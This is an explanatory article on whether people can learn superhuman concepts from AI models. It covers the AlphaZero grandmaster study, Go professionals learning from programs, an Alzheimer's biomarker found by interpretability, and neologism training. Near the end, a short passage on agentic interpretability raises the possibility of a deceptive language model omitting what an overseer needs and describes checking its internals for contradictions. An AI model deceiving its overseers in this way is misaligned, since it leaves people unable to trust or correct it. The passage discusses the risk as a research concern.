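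*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt. The blogger finds the study fascinating but is unsure how much the players learned about the concepts. The blogger argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something critical in the variations. Weighing ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. In the blogger's example, a queen sacrifice, the positions with the pawn on h6 and on h7 look almost the same, yet White has the advantage in one and Black is much better in the other. Even a player who knew all about provoking weaknesses would have to calculate a long way to see that the sacrifice works. The grandmasters may therefore have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well rather than because they lacked a concept.

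This is a good explanation for many of the mistakes in the first phase, but it accounts less well for the later improvement, because nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour. The players may instead have learned which unlikely moves are worth calculating, which is a kind of knowledge. Schut and colleagues can also reply that their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning about familiar ideas. But if the blogger is right, a missed puzzle does not show that a player lacked the concept behind it, and the low scores in the first phase are weak evidence of how much of M−H consists of unfamiliar ideas.

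### Where interpretability came in

The players saw positions and moves, not concept vectors. AlphaZero can produce positions and moves without anyone looking inside it, and chess players already learn from engines this way. Interpretability's contribution was to select the puzzles and group them by concept.

To measure the value of that contribution, an experimenter would have to compare these puzzles with a set chosen without using the activations. A coach could pick that set, or it could be drawn at random from positions where AlphaZero's earlier and later versions disagree. Schut and colleagues did not make this comparison with human players, so the grandmasters' improvement is not evidence that looking inside AlphaZero produced better lessons than its games alone would have.

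Kim and colleagues describe a more direct way to test whether someone has learned a machine's concept. In their example, a model uses examples and quizzes to teach a person a superhuman chess concept. The person then predicts the concept's value in new positions, and the experimenter compares these predictions with the machine's values. This would show whether the person can recognise what the vector represents, whereas a player can match AlphaZero's move for other reasons, including priming or good calculation.

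Researchers can also look for teachable ideas without using activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to write chess ideas as short programs that return true or false for any position. They kept the ideas that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why an engine rates one move above another, they selected ideas that tended to be true after the better move and false after the worse one.

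Fifteen titled players, most of them well below grandmaster level, compared these explanations with those the same language models had produced directly. They preferred the new explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the overall preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev did not test whether anyone learned to play differently, and their study is not a replication of the grandmaster experiment. People can read and check the ideas their method produces, which they cannot do with the concept vectors. But the most common ideas, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, are familiar to any club player.

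### Publication and reception

Schut and colleagues became more cautious between the two versions of their paper. In the October 2023 preprint, they called the result an "important first milestone" in using AI to advance human knowledge. In the March 2025 PNAS version, they write that it "should only be seen as a proof of concept", add the warning about priming, and say that drawing statistical conclusions will take a larger study. But they also describe the gain as statistically significant, and say in the abstract that the experiment shows that machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level". The more cautious statements are somewhat at odds with these claims and fit the data better.

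Later writers have mostly repeated the stronger reading. A month before the PNAS version appeared, Hewitt and colleagues, including Kim, a coauthor of the study, wrote that the four grandmasters had been "successfully taught" concepts that were "alien, but learnable". *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), a paper on generating chess commentary, cites the preprint as evidence that expert models often have superhuman knowledge. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises the human test without assessing it. Lomasov and colleagues call the study the most relevant to their own work on chess; their one reservation is that it covered only standard chess positions. *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), a blog notice that reprints the journal's statement of significance, does not mention how small the experiment was.

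None of these works examines the study's statistics or its lack of a control group. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication with human players, and no letter or commentary on the study in PNAS.

Other researchers could repeat part of the experiment, because Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used. They have not published AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers, which they withhold for privacy. Without these, other researchers cannot extract more concepts from AlphaZero or recalculate the standard error. They can look for concepts in the open-source Leela Chess Zero, using code Poupart has released that extends the same approach, though Poupart did not try to teach the results to anyone.

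The published puzzles would be enough for a larger study with a control group. Its participants would probably be weaker than the original four, and Schut and colleagues caution that other players may need to be taught differently. They also suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. In the original experiment, the grandmasters could see which move AlphaZero preferred but could not use it to find out what was wrong with their own.

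## Evidence from outside chess

Schut and colleagues think people could learn from AI in various domains where it matches or outperforms human experts, but all their evidence comes from chess. Whether their method would work elsewhere depends on how much the study relied on features of chess that other domains may lack.

Chess has ratings that show when a machine is stronger than people, rankings that identify the best pupils, a long record of human play, and puzzles with a best move. The method also needed AlphaZero's search tree, because each concept vector is computed from inequalities between preferred and inferior lines of play. The chess pupils could learn from examples alone, but Schut and colleagues say other domains may need a new language for knowledge found only in the machine.

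### What Go players learned from programs

Go meets all of these conditions, and researchers have far more data on whether its experts learn from superhuman play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move in each position and estimate how often its move and the player's would lead to a win. They scored the quality of the player's move as 100 minus the difference between these two win rates in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

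The quality of players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) separately examined 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and also found an improvement, especially early in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records, and this move tended to come earlier after 2016.

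Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored on average 0.61 points below other moves in their regression, which adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

Go players seem to have learned something from the programs that they could use in new positions, which is what Schut and colleagues require of a concept. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. This is the weakest evidence against memorisation, since players may have copied some of those moves from other programs. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, and in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21. The improvement in these later moves is harder to explain as memorisation.

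A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the programs caused the improvement. The earlier *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) included a comparison group of players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to such programs. The study covered 1.3 million moves from matches between Korean professionals. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players had only its moves to learn from. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, also showed them the alternatives it had considered, with an estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation for each. The gap in quality between the players' moves and the program's barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release, mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Players in military service showed no similar improvement, though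 they also played less, which may account for part of the difference.

What Shin and colleagues call Leela Zero's reasoning process was output from the program's search, available without interpreting the network's activations. The four chess grandmasters studied much the same kind of material. The Go results therefore support the claim that experts can learn from a superhuman program, but weaken the case that they need interpretability to do so.

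Learning from the same AI systems also made the players' openings more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked standard corner opening sequences through nearly 70,000 professional games. Players had almost never used the sequence that became most popular after 2017, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can combine a few familiar corner sequences into new whole-board positions.

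The strongest players changed their play the most. By 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues infer that learning from the programs takes considerable expertise, since the programs do not explain their moves. This supports the decision to teach chess concepts to world champions, although the top players could have produced the same figures by diligently copying the programs.

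The evidence from chess itself is less encouraging. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from engines based on neural networks. But Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Chess probably differs from Go in part because chess players had trained with very strong conventional engines for years, while Go players first faced a superhuman program in 2016. If AlphaZero does contain much knowledge that top chess players could learn, they have not learned it from its games alone, so interpretability could help. It may also be that they have little left to learn.

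### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

By the time PNAS published the chess study, its co-author Thomas McGrath had joined Goodfire, an interpretability research company in San Francisco. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA involved in gene regulation. Prima Mente then used it to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The training samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

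Goodfire's researchers used probes to find that the last layer of Pleiades encodes both a fragment's methylation and its length. To find out which of these the classifier relied on, they then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

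They then tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. A simple statistical model using these 11 reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate group. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5. Models the researchers built the same way from methylation, or from estimates of which cells the fragments came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54.

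These figures are very imprecise because they come from only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so length may not be the better predictor. Goodfire also concedes that length could reflect an accident of data collection rather than the disease, though testing on a separate group partly guards against this. The company's final classifier, which combined all three kinds of measure, scored only 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire says the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed on new data would score the same.

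Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, an overview of the company's biology projects, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The finding is less new than that suggests. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, and a review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, describes a comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The review also mentions the possible use in diagnosis. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's, is easier to defend.

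Goodfire reports no test of whether doctors or biologists could learn to use the finding. They might need little teaching, since "fragment length" was already a scientific term and only its link to a disease came from the model. The case fits Schut and colleagues' definition of M−H, which includes new connections between existing concepts. It is a better example than theirs in one respect, because looking inside the model changed which hypothesis the researchers pursued.

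### Models that predict without explaining

AlphaZero trained on the actual rules of chess, so a concept that helps it win is knowledge about chess. A scientific model trains on measurements and may predict them well without capturing what produced them. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) therefore object to interpretability as a route to discovery, since it interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". One of their examples is a study of models that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. They conclude that researchers have to build explanatory structure into training and cannot count on extracting it afterwards. They are not writing about games, but they identify a serious obstacle to applying the chess method in science.

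Research in biology gives Schut's case some support. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, analyzed Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features extracted from the models matched entries in databases of known biology, such as groups of genes that work together. But the models had mostly learned which genes tend to be active at the same time, and very little about which genes control which.

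The best reply is that people can use a regularity without knowing its cause, provided that they test it outside the model. For example, *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracts from scGPT a compact algorithm for studying how blood cells form, and reports that it is competitive with other methods. This reply defends interpretability as a source of hypotheses, but it does not justify the filters from the chess study, because a spurious pattern can be both teachable to another network and absent from human records. Detecting such a pattern in biology requires an experiment, whereas in chess a bad idea eventually loses games.

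### Correct results in mathematics

Mathematicians can check an answer more conclusively than biologists can, but they may still not understand the idea behind a correct answer. If an AI system refuted a conjecture about polynomials with a single counterexample, mathematicians could confirm it by calculation, perhaps within minutes, without learning why the conjecture fails or how the system found the example.

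They would then know that the example works but not how to find the next one, much like the commentators after move 37. The refutation would settle the question, but much of the value of mathematics lies in understanding, which verification alone does not provide.

Mathematicians might recover the idea by studying the finished result, as Go players studied Leela Zero's continuations. An interpretability researcher would have to show that the model's activations contain something useful that is missing from the written result.

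### New words for machine concepts

Language models can describe things in words, but existing words may not fit their concepts. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose inventing new ones. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and leave everything else in the model unchanged. Training adjusts only the word's embedding, E, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each training example has a prompt x that contains the word, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The method solves

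minimise over E the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L is low when the model favours the chosen response. The word comes to mean whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. These pairs do the job that preferred and inferior rollouts did in chess, so the method needs no search tree.

Two of the three experiments teach the machine a human concept. In one, the researchers asked Gemma, a Google language model, for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met either requirement on the test questions when the instruction used the word "ensure", but it did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure".

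The third experiment tries to convey a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. It handled the negation without having been trained on it. The answers show something about how Gemma judges quality, such as that it gives refusals low scores, but this is hardly superhuman knowledge.

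In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and brevity, and asked the model what each meant. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's description. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

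When Gemma was asked for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, it oddly included "lack". When the researchers requested "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened responses from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

This result shows a limit of the test. A description scores well if it makes the model behave as the new word does, and "lack" scored fairly well although no human reader would take it to mean "brief". The researchers could see the mismatch because they had chosen the concept themselves. They could not check a concept from M−H this way, so they could not infer from a high score that they had understood the description.

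Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing language is enough, since people can describe a new idea at greater length. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". The Alzheimer's case gives the objection some support, because ordinary scientific terms were enough there. The chess concepts support the reply, since their discoverers struggled to say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common.

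### Models as teachers

Kim and colleagues propose that the model itself do the teaching. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model holds a long conversation with a user, estimates what the user knows and misunderstands, and tailors its explanations to help the user understand the model better. In one of their hypothetical examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces and names a new concept and designs puzzles that lead up to it, while the player asks questions.

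This would provide the interaction that the grandmasters lacked, but it would be hard to evaluate. Each learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers would struggle to tell what made a difference. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some human learners, but they still want to measure whether real users get better at a task.

The approach also depends on the AI system being honest. The grandmasters' lessons came from AlphaZero's search, and AlphaZero could not tailor them to mislead anyone. A deceptive language model could leave out exactly what an overseer needs to know. Kim and colleagues therefore favour inspecting a model's internals directly in high-stakes safety work where the model may be deceptive. They also propose that researchers alter a model's internals while questioning it, and look for contradictions between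 its explanations and the effects they observe.

### The domains compared

The biology row refers to the Alzheimer's case.

| Domain | Sign that the machine knows more | Contrast for finding concepts | Record of human knowledge | Experts to teach | Checkable answer | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Results, Elo ratings | Search tree | Centuries of games | Ranked | Yes | Four players improved; no control group |
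| Go | Results, ratings | Search tree | Decades of professional games | Ranked | Yes | Professionals improved, without interpretability |
| Biology | Accuracy in small samples | Patients and healthy people | Scattered literature | Specialists, unranked | Diagnosis yes, cause only by experiment | Untested |
| Mathematics | Solutions to open problems | No ready-made source | Published literature | Recognised, unranked | Yes for results, no for understanding | Untested |
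| Language models | Depends on the task | Chosen and rejected responses | Too broad to define | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Untested for machine concepts |
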